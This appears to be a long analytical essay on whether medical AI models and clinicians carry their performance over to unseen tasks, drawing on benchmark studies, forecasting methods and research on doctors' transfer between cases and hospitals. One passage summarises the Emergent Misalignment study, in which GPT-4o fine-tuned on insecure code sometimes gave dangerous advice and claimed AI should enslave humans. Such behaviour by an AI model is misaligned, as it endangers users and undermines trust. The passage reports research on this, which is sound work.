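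A model that does well on a test may have seen the cases before. To avoid this, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had doctors write ten new scenarios about common conditions for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three models from 2024 each answered every scenario 60 times. GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers, Llama 3 in 99.2% and Command R+ in 90.8%. The models can't have memorised these scenarios, so they must have applied what they had learned from other text.

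Models' scores on different tasks are also correlated. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, in which three underlying factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic command of language) accounted for 82% of the variation in language models' scores on 27 tasks. A model that does well on some of these tasks will therefore usually do well on others that draw on the same factors.

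This correlation helps a hospital choose between two models, but it doesn't show that the better one is good enough. It is also unclear how new any clinical task is to a general-purpose model. These models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it medical, and companies often don't disclose what they used, so a task that is new to the hospital may be well covered in the model's training text.

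### Evidence that it spreads unevenly

#### Exam questions without the familiar answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason through exam questions or recognise answers they have seen. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard test built from medical licensing exams, and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, the researchers gave six models the original and altered versions of those 68 questions.

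| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The article's text and table don't match on which middle model had which drop, so the three rows from Claude to GPT-4o are less certain than the others. Even so, every model did worse, and the two designed to reason step by step before answering had the smallest drops.

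Choosing "none of the other answers" means ruling out every alternative, which is harder than recognising a good answer. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model which truly reasoned would score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. People might also do worse, but the researchers didn't test any, so nobody can say how much of the drop is specific to AI. The result is still worrying for clinical use, where the right diagnosis is sometimes one that nobody has suggested.

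#### Changing a judgment when new facts arrive

Medical schools use script concordance tests to see how trainees revise a judgment when they learn something new. A question might describe a plan to renew a patient's lisinopril, then add that the patient's creatinine has risen sharply. The trainee must say whether this makes renewal more appropriate, less appropriate or neither, and by how much. In some questions, the new fact should not change the trainee's judgment. The score depends on how closely the trainee agrees with a panel of experts.

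McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten sets used in several countries and specialties. The preprint of their study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the published version, which covered ten models. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored highest at 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, o1-preview 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the question sets, but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

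The models tended to be overconfident, changing their judgements a lot where the experts changed theirs little or not at all. ICT&health's *Study* (2025) reports that the models had particular trouble with irrelevant facts, which they tried to explain and experienced clinicians quickly dismissed. This could make an AI that handles prescription renewals escalate too many harmless cases, or approve a dangerous one too confidently.

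DeepSeek-R1 did far better than GPT-4o on the test in which Bedi and colleagues removed the familiar answer, but clearly worse on the test of revising judgments. A hospital that chose a model using only one of these tests could pick the weaker model for the other task.

Exam scores are a poor guide here too. In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, by Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, o3 answered 93.6% of written questions correctly. Its 67.8% from McCoy and colleagues is on a different scale, because it measures agreement with a panel whose members may disagree among themselves. A model could also lose points for a correct judgment that was bolder than the panel's. The comparison with attending physicians is more informative than the raw score, because the physicians were scored the same way.

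#### When members of the public use the model

Bean and colleagues also tested whether the three models could help people without medical training. Between August and October 2024, they randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

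The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The control group, who did not use a model, had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as those of the model users. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

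The transcripts show that information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they used the models' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, largely because people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the story, and the person added more symptoms later in just seven of those. In at least 47% of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant didn't list one. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct, and people couldn't reliably pick out the right ones.

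Some failures came from the models. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models had the medical knowledge to diagnose from a complete description, but that success didn't carry over to the separate task of getting the description from a worried person. AMIE's later results suggest that developers can fix part of this problem by instructing a model to take a history before suggesting anything, as AMIE was. But AMIE gave its list of diagnoses to clinicians, so the study didn't test whether patients could use such a list.

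Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios they found hard were not the ones that real people found hard. Either test would have misled a company that relied on it before launch.

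### Do newer models still fail?

All three teams tested models that developers have since replaced, and no one appears to have published reruns of their tests on models from 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but don't know whether this would help the people who use them.

Other tests cover newer models, and the results are still uneven. A team led by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 written cases, adding information in stages as a doctor would receive it. According to Medical Economics, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the facts. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which a doctor has to do while facts are still missing. Strict marking may partly explain this failure rate. Newer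 models generally did modestly better. GPT-5 (August 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025) had the highest overall score, 78%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%, Mass General Brigham reports.

GPT-5's results also vary between closely related subjects. In *Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?*, it correctly answered 91% of questions in physical therapy, 83% in speech-language pathology and 79% in occupational therapy. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) tested it on medical images. GPT-5 did considerably better than earlier models on mammograms but was only moderately accurate on brain tumours, and its results on pathology slides depended on the task.

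More reasoning doesn't help on every task. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* describes a test on radiology guidelines in which GPT-5 was right 96.5% of the time in its slower "Thinking" mode and 88.5% in its fast "Instant" mode. When another team asked GPT-5.2 to grade patients' fitness for anaesthesia, the fast mode agreed with specialists 75% of the time and the slower mode 68.8%. That difference could be due to chance, but few people would have predicted from the radiology result that the fast mode would score higher.

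GPT-5.5's agreement with the breast cancer team also varied by treatment. It was highest for treatments that follow from the tumour's biology and a guideline, such as hormone therapy, and less consistent for operations that require judgment about the individual woman.

The most recent models have trouble with long medical records. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* ranks them on tasks from the company Wisedocs, in which a model must combine information scattered across many documents, as insurance claims assessors do. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each. Whether 44% is bad depends on how well claims professionals would do on the same records. The tasks resemble the lisinopril case, in which somebody had to find the decisive fact in a hospital letter and connect it to the prescription.

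HealthRex reports similar results on 100 tasks based on patient records. Clinical reasoning was the largest category of failure for each of the 12 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The categories are measured as shares of each model's failures, so they don't show how often it failed.

The older findings therefore don't show that current models would lose 37 points on altered questions. But models with high exam scores still do much worse on some other tasks, and it's hard to predict which ones.

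### Why a benchmark score predicts so little

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Sun and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks lack explanatory and predictive power, because a total score doesn't show what kind of mistakes a model makes or how it will do on the next patient or on a task outside the test. For example, GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exams but sometimes chose answers describing things a doctor must never do. A model that occasionally makes such mistakes can have the same score as one that misses a few obscure facts.

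Model developers may also have trained on the benchmark questions, which raises a score without improving performance on anything else. Many benchmarks also don't measure what their names suggest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. One set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required considerable knowledge and several other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. Some tests of reasoning about time contained questions of nearly the same difficulty, so they couldn't show the level of difficulty at which a model starts to fail.

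Tests of medical AI also differ greatly from clinical work. A review described in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models for health care used real patient data. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, says in the article that exam questions became popular because they are easy to obtain. She wants researchers to build tests from the questions that clinicians and patients ask these systems.

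Better benchmarks would improve measurement. They wouldn't by themselves tell a hospital how a model will do on a task that no benchmark covers.

### Forecasting success on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to do that. They describe a task by what it demands and a model by what it can do, and then compare the two. Their method has four steps:

1. They wrote scales for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and knowledge of applied science. Each runs from 0 (the task doesn't need this) to 5 or more. A further scale records how hard it is to guess the answer.
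2. A language model rated 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks, on every scale. GPT-4o does the rating, according to *Scales++* (2025), a later paper that uses the same scales. People checked a sample of the ratings.
3. They ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
4. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

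Suppose an AI's ability level is 4 for medical knowledge but only 2 for identifying relevant information. It will probably fail on a renewal that requires level 1 knowledge but level 4 skill at finding the one relevant line in a long record. This forecast also shows why the AI would fail, so a developer would know what to improve.

Zhou and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well the forecasts separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. A forecast that gave every question the same chance of success, equal to the model's average accuracy, would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

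| What the program had to predict | Average for 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Questions from tasks it had not seen | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks it had not seen | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

These results show that performance on new tasks can be predicted to some extent. They are also better than the alternatives' results on unseen benchmarks, where a much larger program that Zhou and colleagues trained on the questions' text scored 0.69, and a simpler one that used only word patterns scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

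The forecasts are still too weak to replace review in the way some researchers hope. Sun and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the ability scales, propose that clinics accept an AI's output when a forecast predicts clear success, reject it when the forecast predicts failure, and ask a clinician only about borderline cases. A similar scheme for o1, which got 157 of every 1,000 questions wrong, could send the riskiest 200 answers to a reviewer. If the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, she would see about 98 of the errors on familiar tasks and about 65 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 31 if the 200 were chosen at random. On unseen benchmarks, about 92 errors would remain among the 800 unchecked answers.

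The program was better at estimating overall error rates. On unseen benchmarks, its predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. A hospital could use an estimate this accurate to decide against piloting a model that will probably fail a fifth of the time at a new task. It couldn't use one to show that an AI will err in only 2% of renewals, because an uncertainty of 4 points is larger than the error rate.

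Other limits also matter for medicine. The questions were all text, few involved a changing conversation, and only about 300 required much understanding of what other people think or feel. Failures of this kind were much of what went wrong between Bean's participants and their chatbots. The strongest model tested was o1, from December 2024. Forecasts deteriorated most for models that reason step by step, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's models are stronger, so the same questions would challenge them even less. The researchers expect more varied questions to make forecasts for new benchmarks as accurate as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't shown this.

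### Training on one subject can change behaviour in another

A model's performance can also change on tasks that its developer didn't mean to affect. Developers often fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further on examples of one kind of work. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws that users hadn't asked for. The examples had nothing to do with health or ethics, but when asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

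The effect disappeared when the training examples kept the same insecure code but had the users ask for it to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues had no complete explanation.

The experiment shows that a developer can't assume that training affects only the subject it covers. It used deliberately harmful examples, so it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning on clinical notes makes a model dangerous. But if a company fine-tuned its renewal AI to write shorter messages, it would have to repeat the clinical tests as well as test the messages, because the AI might have stopped asking about kidney disease.

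### Two arguments from ignorance of the mechanism

Nobody can fully explain these models, and people draw opposite conclusions from this about human review. Some argue that a clinician must review every output, because a general-purpose model will be given tasks it wasn't tested on and nobody understands how it will behave on them.

Nobody can explain how models generalise to new tasks, but this argument for human review depends on the claim that nobody can predict how well they will perform. That claim is too strong, given the results on ability scales. A defender of the argument can instead claim that nobody can predict performance accurately enough to keep patients safe, which the evidence supports for now.

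Even then, the premises support only part of the conclusion. They give a reason to review what the AI does on untested tasks, but not its thousandth routine renewal of a drug for which it has a measured record. If the software could reliably keep the AI to tested tasks, even that reason would no longer apply. But the software would have to recognise when a patient's message falls outside those tasks, and the overconfidence that McCoy and colleagues found is a reason to doubt that it could. In a separate study, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were also overconfident on problems they often got wrong. *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* put cases to ChatGPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including some on which clinicians disagreed with each other, and none of the models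 declined to answer any of them.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a reviewer handles unfamiliar cases better than the AI. Some critics reply that how clinicians generalise is no better understood than how models do.

The opposing argument starts from ordinary medical practice:

1. Medicine accepts treatments whose mechanism is unknown when trials show that they do more good than harm.
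2. An AI whose mechanism is unknown should have to meet the same standard.
3. Therefore, once trials show that an AI is safe without review, nobody needs to understand how it generalises.

A treatment can be worth using before anyone fully understands how it works. Psychiatrists, for example, have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it steadies mood. The same argument holds for a device like IDx-DR, which has one task, one type of camera and a trial of that exact use. Requiring an explanation of its inner workings before it could screen patients would set a standard that many drugs fail.

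Trial results are a less reliable guide for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A trial of lithium in bipolar disorder is no evidence that it treats migraine, and a doctor who prescribed it for migraine would know that the trial didn't cover that use. A chat system can move from a tested use to an untested one in the middle of a conversation without anyone noticing. Lithium will also be the same substance next year, whereas the company that supplies the model may have replaced it by then. The altered exam questions and the study of public users show how misleading a test result can be when the real task differs a little from the tested one.

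Even though lithium has been tested in trials, doctors still test patients' blood regularly, because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one and the drug can damage the kidneys. The comparison with drugs therefore supports testing clinical AI, then monitoring it, and running a new trial for each substantially new use.

The argument also depends on trials showing that an AI is safe without review. Some of that evidence exists for the imaging devices, but nobody has yet published a direct comparison of care with and without review for language models that make treatment decisions.

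## How well do clinicians' own skills carry over to new tasks and settings?

Clinicians' skills carry over well to some kinds of new work and poorly to others. Surgical trainees who practise on a simulator make fewer errors on real patients, and hospital patients survive about as often under temporary doctors as under permanent ones. But a physician's success on one diagnostic problem only weakly predicts success on the next, and physicians stay confident on hard cases that they usually get wrong. The argument for mandatory review depends on clinicians judging unfamiliar cases more safely than an AI would, but very few studies have tested clinicians on unfamiliar work without colleagues to help them.

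### From one diagnosis to the next

#### Case specificity

A clinician's success on one case only weakly predicts success on another, a finding called case specificity. Medical educators had once hoped to teach diagnosis as a general skill, so that a student who learned to reason well about chest pain would also reason well about a rash. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka studied experienced physicians working through simulated cases (*Medical Problem Solving*, 1978). The physicians thought of a few possible diagnoses early and used later findings to choose between them. Yet a physician who did well on one case often did badly on another, even though she used the same method for both.

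A physician's result on one case can be a weak predictor of their result on another. Suppose 70% of physicians get each of two cases right, and the correlation between the two results is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A physician who got the first case right would have a 76% chance of getting the second right, compared with 56% for one who got the first wrong.

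Case specificity slowly undermined the idea of a general problem-solving skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of problem-based learning (in which students learn by working through cases), describes a split between teachers who wanted to train the skill and teachers who used cases to build knowledge. In 1985, Christine McGuire complained that professional evaluators were still "pursuing that chimera" of a general ability, although study after study had failed to find it. She also doubted that physicians were testing hypotheses, arguing that a doctor who thinks of a diagnosis within moments of meeting a patient is probably matching a pattern. By 2002, Elstein had become a critic of the theory his own research had helped to establish.

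Some clinical skills may vary less from case to case. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* compared students' mistakes across three simulated encounters: a vague complaint, pain after an operation, and a headache. The frequency of 7 of the 14 problems with interviewing patients differed between cases, but the frequency of problems with physical examination and professionalism did not. A student may therefore examine patients clumsily whatever their complaint, but forget different questions depending on the complaint. The study included only students who had failed these encounters, so the pattern may not hold for competent doctors.

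#### How much of the variation is noise?

Researchers disagree about how much of case specificity reflects real differences in a physician's skill from case to case. A physician's score on one case depends partly on luck, such as whether she remembers one fact or how the examiner interprets an ambiguous answer. Luck lowers the correlation between scores on different cases even if the underlying skill is general.

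The standard correction for this uses a test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If two cases are equally reliable:

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability

An observed correlation of 0.2 between physicians' scores on two cases could come from a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.25, which would mean that physicians have a broad skill and the test measures it badly. It could also come from a true correlation of 0.25 and a reliability of 0.8, which would mean that the test is good and the skill is narrow. The scores on the two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

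Asking several questions about each case helps researchers tell whether a physician's performance depends on the case. If her answers are much more consistent within a case than across cases, the case itself matters. If they are no more consistent, most of the variation comes from individual questions or chance, and calling it case specificity is misleading.

Either way, an examiner can't reliably judge a physician from a few cases. If the correlation between scores on different cases is 0.2, the examiner needs 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8. The dispute matters more for human review, because it affects how a clinic should choose reviewers. If the skill is broad and merely hard to measure, a good physician will probably also review unfamiliar cases well. If the skill is narrow, the clinic needs to know whether she has dealt with that kind of case before.

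#### Familiar patterns and irrelevant details

Research on expertise gives reason to expect at least some real case specificity. According to *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies*, experienced doctors build up "illness scripts", or remembered patterns of typical diseases. They solve a new case by recognising that it resembles an old one and recalling the solution. A kidney specialist who has often seen blood-pressure drugs cause trouble might be suspicious of the lisinopril renewal at once, while a skin specialist with the same licence might not.

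Doctors can also use what the same article calls a scheme, a mental map that branches from a symptom to its possible causes, with a test at each fork. A doctor with a good scheme for difficulty swallowing could work towards diagnosing a disease she has never seen in a patient. Schemes transfer better than recognition does, but only to cases where the doctor has a scheme for the symptom.

Experiments by Kevin Eva, Geoffrey Norman and others suggest that people often fail to apply a principle they have learned when a new problem looks different, even if its underlying structure is the same. This can happen to a clinician who sees two patients with the same disease but different symptoms, for example if one complains of tiredness and the other of breathlessness.

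A physician may also see two patients with the same symptoms and findings but reach different diagnoses because, for example, one patient is upset or speaks little English. Steven Durning and colleagues study this problem, which they call context specificity. McCoy and colleagues found a similar weakness in the language models they tested, which tried to explain irrelevant facts that experienced clinicians dismissed. But clinicians who ignore such facts on a written test may not do so with an angry patient in the room.

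### From the simulator to the operating room

Procedures provide better evidence of transfer, because researchers can randomly assign people to practise and then watch them operate. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence* describes a trial, published in 2002, in which Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to standard training with or without extra practice on a virtual-reality simulator. When each resident then operated on a real patient, the simulator group made significantly fewer errors and performed more consistently. Grantcharov and colleagues ran a similar trial with 20 trainees in 2004, assessing them on real patients before and after the training period. Those who used the simulator improved more in speed, errors and economy of movement.

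Both trials were small, but they tested people on real operations, which is rare in this literature. Other trials, on pigs, found narrower benefits. *Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency* describes a German study in which medical students removed the gallbladder from a dead pig. The 40 students in the simulator group took about a quarter less time and made 22% fewer movements than the 20 who had no training, but examiners' ratings of their surgical skill did not differ significantly. *Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which 12 urology residents removed a kidney from a pig. Those who had practised on a simulator scored higher for efficiency, but not significantly higher for handling tissue, judging depth, using both hands or working independently. With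 only 12 residents, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In all four trials, the simulator imitated the kind of surgery the trainees were about to do. *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training* describes an experiment, published by Yang and colleagues in 2018, on transfer between two operations. After the same basic training, one group practised removing an appendix before removing a gallbladder, and the other did them in the reverse order. Those who had already done the appendix operation moved more efficiently when they removed the gallbladder, but they were not significantly faster or safer. The experiment was done entirely on a simulator, so it is weak evidence about real patients. It suggests that skill in handling the instruments carries over between operations, while safety may depend more on knowing the particular operation.

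### One surgeon at several hospitals

Even experienced surgeons' results may depend on where they work. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied cardiac surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same period. This design avoids a common problem with studies of people who change jobs, which is that a surgeon who does better after moving may simply have had more practice by then.

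An earlier version, Huckman and Pisano (2003), *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, gives the data and the size of the effects. It covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at two or more hospitals. The outcome was death in hospital, adjusted for how sick the patients were.

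Some surgeons had very different results at different hospitals. One did about two-thirds of his operations at a hospital where 0.7% of his patients died. At his other hospital, 6.8% died. After adjustment for the patients' health, his death rate at the second hospital was still five times as high. Huckman and Pisano picked this surgeon because the contrast was so large. A gap like this can also arise by chance when a surgeon does few operations at one hospital.

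To look for a general pattern, they tested whether the number of operations a surgeon performed in one quarter predicted deaths among his patients in the next. The table shows the effect of a large increase (one standard deviation) in each kind of experience, compared with a typical predicted death rate of 1.8%.

| Where the surgeon did more operations | Change in the death rate at this hospital |
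|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 0.26 percentage points lower |
| This hospital | 0.34 points lower |
| Other hospitals | 0.01 points lower, not statistically significant |

Patients' risk of death was almost a fifth lower when the clinician had done more operations at the same hospital, but more operations at other hospitals barely changed it. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

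Part of a surgeon's performance does seem to carry over between hospitals. Surgeons with higher adjusted death rates across all their hospitals in one quarter tended to have worse results in the next. This is an imperfect test, however, because the overall rate includes the surgeon's operations at the hospital in question. The benefit of recent practice at one hospital did not carry over to others.

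Huckman and Pisano considered two explanations for why a surgeon's experience at the same hospital mattered more than experience elsewhere. One is familiarity with the team. Cardiac surgeons work with an anaesthetist, nurses and technicians whom the hospital usually employs, and people who know each other well can work together with very little talking. The other is influence, because a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may be able to demand its best nurses. To test this, they added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the analysis. The surgeon's own volume at that hospital still mattered, which points towards familiarity. But the gap between experience at the same hospital and elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, and a surgeon's volume and share of the hospital's cases are so closely related that their effects are hard to separate. Huckman and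 Pisano call their evidence for familiarity preliminary in the final article.

Surgeons also choose which hospital to use for each patient, and risk adjustment can account only for risks that appear in the records. A surgeon might do more operations at a hospital because his results there are good. Using the previous quarter's volume reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

If the effect is causal, it would matter to patients. Huckman and Pisano estimated that moving every surgeon's cases to his main hospital would prevent about 12 of the state's roughly 598 annual deaths after bypass surgery (2%). The estimate assumes that all the surgeons and hospitals start with average death rates.

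Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, found similar evidence about teams in records of two heart procedures from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Fewer patients died within 30 days when the doctor who did the procedure had worked more with the physicians who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience went with a 10 to 14% fall in deaths. Some of what looks like a clinician's individual skill therefore comes from the group she works with, so a hospital that compares an AI with its doctors is partly comparing it with those groups.

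### From one workplace to another

#### Temporary doctors

Temporary doctors do a familiar job in an unfamiliar place, so comparing them with permanent doctors tests how well clinicians' skills carry over to new settings. *Association Between Treatment by Locum Tenens Internal Medicine Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Blumenthal, Olenski and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison using data on 1,818,873 Medicare patients hospitalized in the US between 2009 and 2014. Within 30 days, 8.8% of the temporary doctors' patients and 8.7% of the permanent doctors' patients died, according to Shute (2017), *Substitute Physicians Are Safe for Patients, Study Shows*, and the difference was not statistically significant.

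Other outcomes did differ. AHRQ PSNet's *Association between treatment by locum tenens internal medicine physicians and 30-day mortality* notes that patients of temporary doctors had longer stays and higher costs but were less likely to return to hospital. The stays may have been longer partly because a doctor who doesn't know the local services takes more time to arrange a safe discharge.

Deaths were somewhat more common at hospitals that used temporary doctors less often. Blumenthal suggested in Harvard Gazette's *If fill-in physicians provide care, hospital mortality stays steady* (2017) that these hospitals may be remote, short of money, or lacking good systems for helping temporary doctors fit in. If the last reason is right, the steady average mortality depends partly on hospitals that support temporary doctors well.

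English general practice shows a similar pattern. Grigoroglou, Walshe and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors*, used the records of about 3.5 million patients at 407 practices from 2010 to 2022. They found no evidence of a difference in emergency hospital admissions or in 8 of 11 measures of hazardous prescribing. But the two groups worked somewhat differently:

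| What happened at or after the consultation | Permanent doctors | Temporary doctors | Adjusted odds with a temporary doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic prescription | 9.0% | 10.6% | 22% higher |
| Any test | 3.2% | 2.8% | 19% lower |
| Referral | 4.3% | 3.9% | 15% lower |
| Return to the practice within 7 days | 8.2% | 6.9% | 12% lower |

The temporary doctors' patients were younger, with a mean age of 42 rather than 46, and had fewer illnesses. The analysis adjusted for both, but permanent doctors may also have kept their most complicated patients in ways the records don't show. It is also unclear which group's habits were better. Fewer return visits could mean that patients were satisfied or that they waited for their usual doctor. Fewer tests could mean less waste, or that doctors renewing lisinopril were less likely to check kidney function.

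Grigoroglou and colleagues think the practice where doctors work probably shapes the care they give, whether they are temporary or permanent. *Locum doctor working and quality and safety* reports interviews with 130 people in English health care, including temporary doctors, colleagues and patients. Interviewees described familiarity with an organisation, its staff and its patients as essential to safe care. Some temporary doctors also practised defensively because they felt exposed and poorly supported.

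#### Doctors who trained abroad

Doctors who train in one country and work in another face a bigger change, with different drugs, records, laws and diseases. *Quality of care delivered by general internists in US hospitals* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2017) compared general internists who had graduated from US and foreign medical schools. The data covered 44,227 internists, 44% of whom had graduated abroad, and 1,215,490 Medicare hospital admissions between 2011 and 2014.

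After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, 11.2% of the foreign graduates' patients died within 30 days, compared with 11.6% of the US graduates' patients. The foreign graduates' patients had 5% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 4% to 7%). Their readmission rate was the same, and their care cost $47 more per admission.

Sicker patients might have gone more often to either foreign or US graduates, so the researchers repeated the analysis with hospitalists, physicians who treat only hospital patients and usually work in shifts. Patients get whichever hospitalist is on duty when they arrive, which is close to random assignment. The death rate was 10.8% for patients of foreign graduates and 11.4% for patients of US graduates.

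The study gives good evidence that foreign graduates who practise in the US provide safe hospital care. It is much weaker evidence that medical skill carries over between countries on its own, because the US had selected and retrained these doctors. Only 49.4% of foreign graduates who applied for US residency programmes got a place, compared with 94.0% of graduates of US schools that award the MD degree. All the foreign graduates in the study had to pass the US licensing exams and complete a US residency, though many had already completed one at home. Their average age was 46, so most had also had years to get used to American hospitals.

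A proper test of transfer would measure how these doctors performed in their first weeks in the country, including those the programmes rejected. Nobody runs this test because letting them treat patients alone could put the patients at risk.

The result may also not apply to other specialties or countries. Tsugawa and colleagues cite a study of heart attacks in Ontario and one of surgeons in two US states, both of which found no difference in patient deaths between locally trained and foreign-trained doctors. *Engagement, not personal characteristics, was associated with the seriousness of regulatory adjudication* looked at UK doctors who had faced a disciplinary tribunal, and found no difference in the seriousness of the outcome by where they had qualified. This is weak evidence about the quality of care, because most doctors never face a tribunal.

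#### Doctors redeployed during COVID-19

COVID-19 forced hospitals to give clinicians new tasks as well as new workplaces. At a Japanese hospital in early 2021, doctors who did not specialise in respiratory infections treated 160 of 300 COVID-19 inpatients. *Surgeons' involvement in COVID-19 treatment* reports that the 43 patients assigned to the surgery department did no worse than the others. This is one of the few direct comparisons of doctors working outside their specialty, but 43 patients are too few to rule out a serious difference in outcomes.

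Most other studies compared temporary intensive care units with established ones. In *Temporary ICUs during the COVID-19 pandemic first wave*, a Paris hospital initially sent 37 of 59 patients to a temporary unit, where intensive care and anaesthesia staff worked together under a common protocol. Death rates were similar, but with groups of 37 and 22 patients, and about a third of patients dying, even a difference of roughly 25 percentage points could have been due to chance. The hospital also kept patients who needed dialysis or an artificial lung out of the temporary unit.

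*Patient care in rapid-expansion intensive care units during the COVID-19 pandemic crisis* likewise found no significant difference in deaths after a hospital turned operating rooms and recovery areas into intensive care units in under ten days, with few critical care specialists. *Comparative Outcomes Between Classic and Silent ICU Models During COVID-19 Surge* also found similar results in a ward that a Taiwanese medical centre converted into an intensive care unit with remote monitoring.

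National data from Belgium are less reassuring. *The role of organizational characteristics on the outcome of COVID-19 patients* found that 36.1% of the patients died in hospital. Death rates varied widely between centres and were higher where intensive care units overflowed and where a larger share of beds had been newly added. This may be because staff were unfamiliar with the work, but overflowing hospitals were also short of equipment, nurses and time.

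During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals mostly avoided giving staff completely unfamiliar work. *Workforce strategies during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a German survey, found that 82.9% of hospitals moved anaesthetists into intensive care, where many of their skills apply directly, and 80.5% said they had not moved in any doctors without intensive care training. *Physician Workforce Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic at an Academic Medical Center* reports that 71 of the 104 physicians who helped with acute care at a US medical centre were internists. The 19 paediatricians looked after patients without COVID-19, surgeons inserted lines into veins and arteries, and orthopaedic surgeons helped nurses turn patients onto their fronts.

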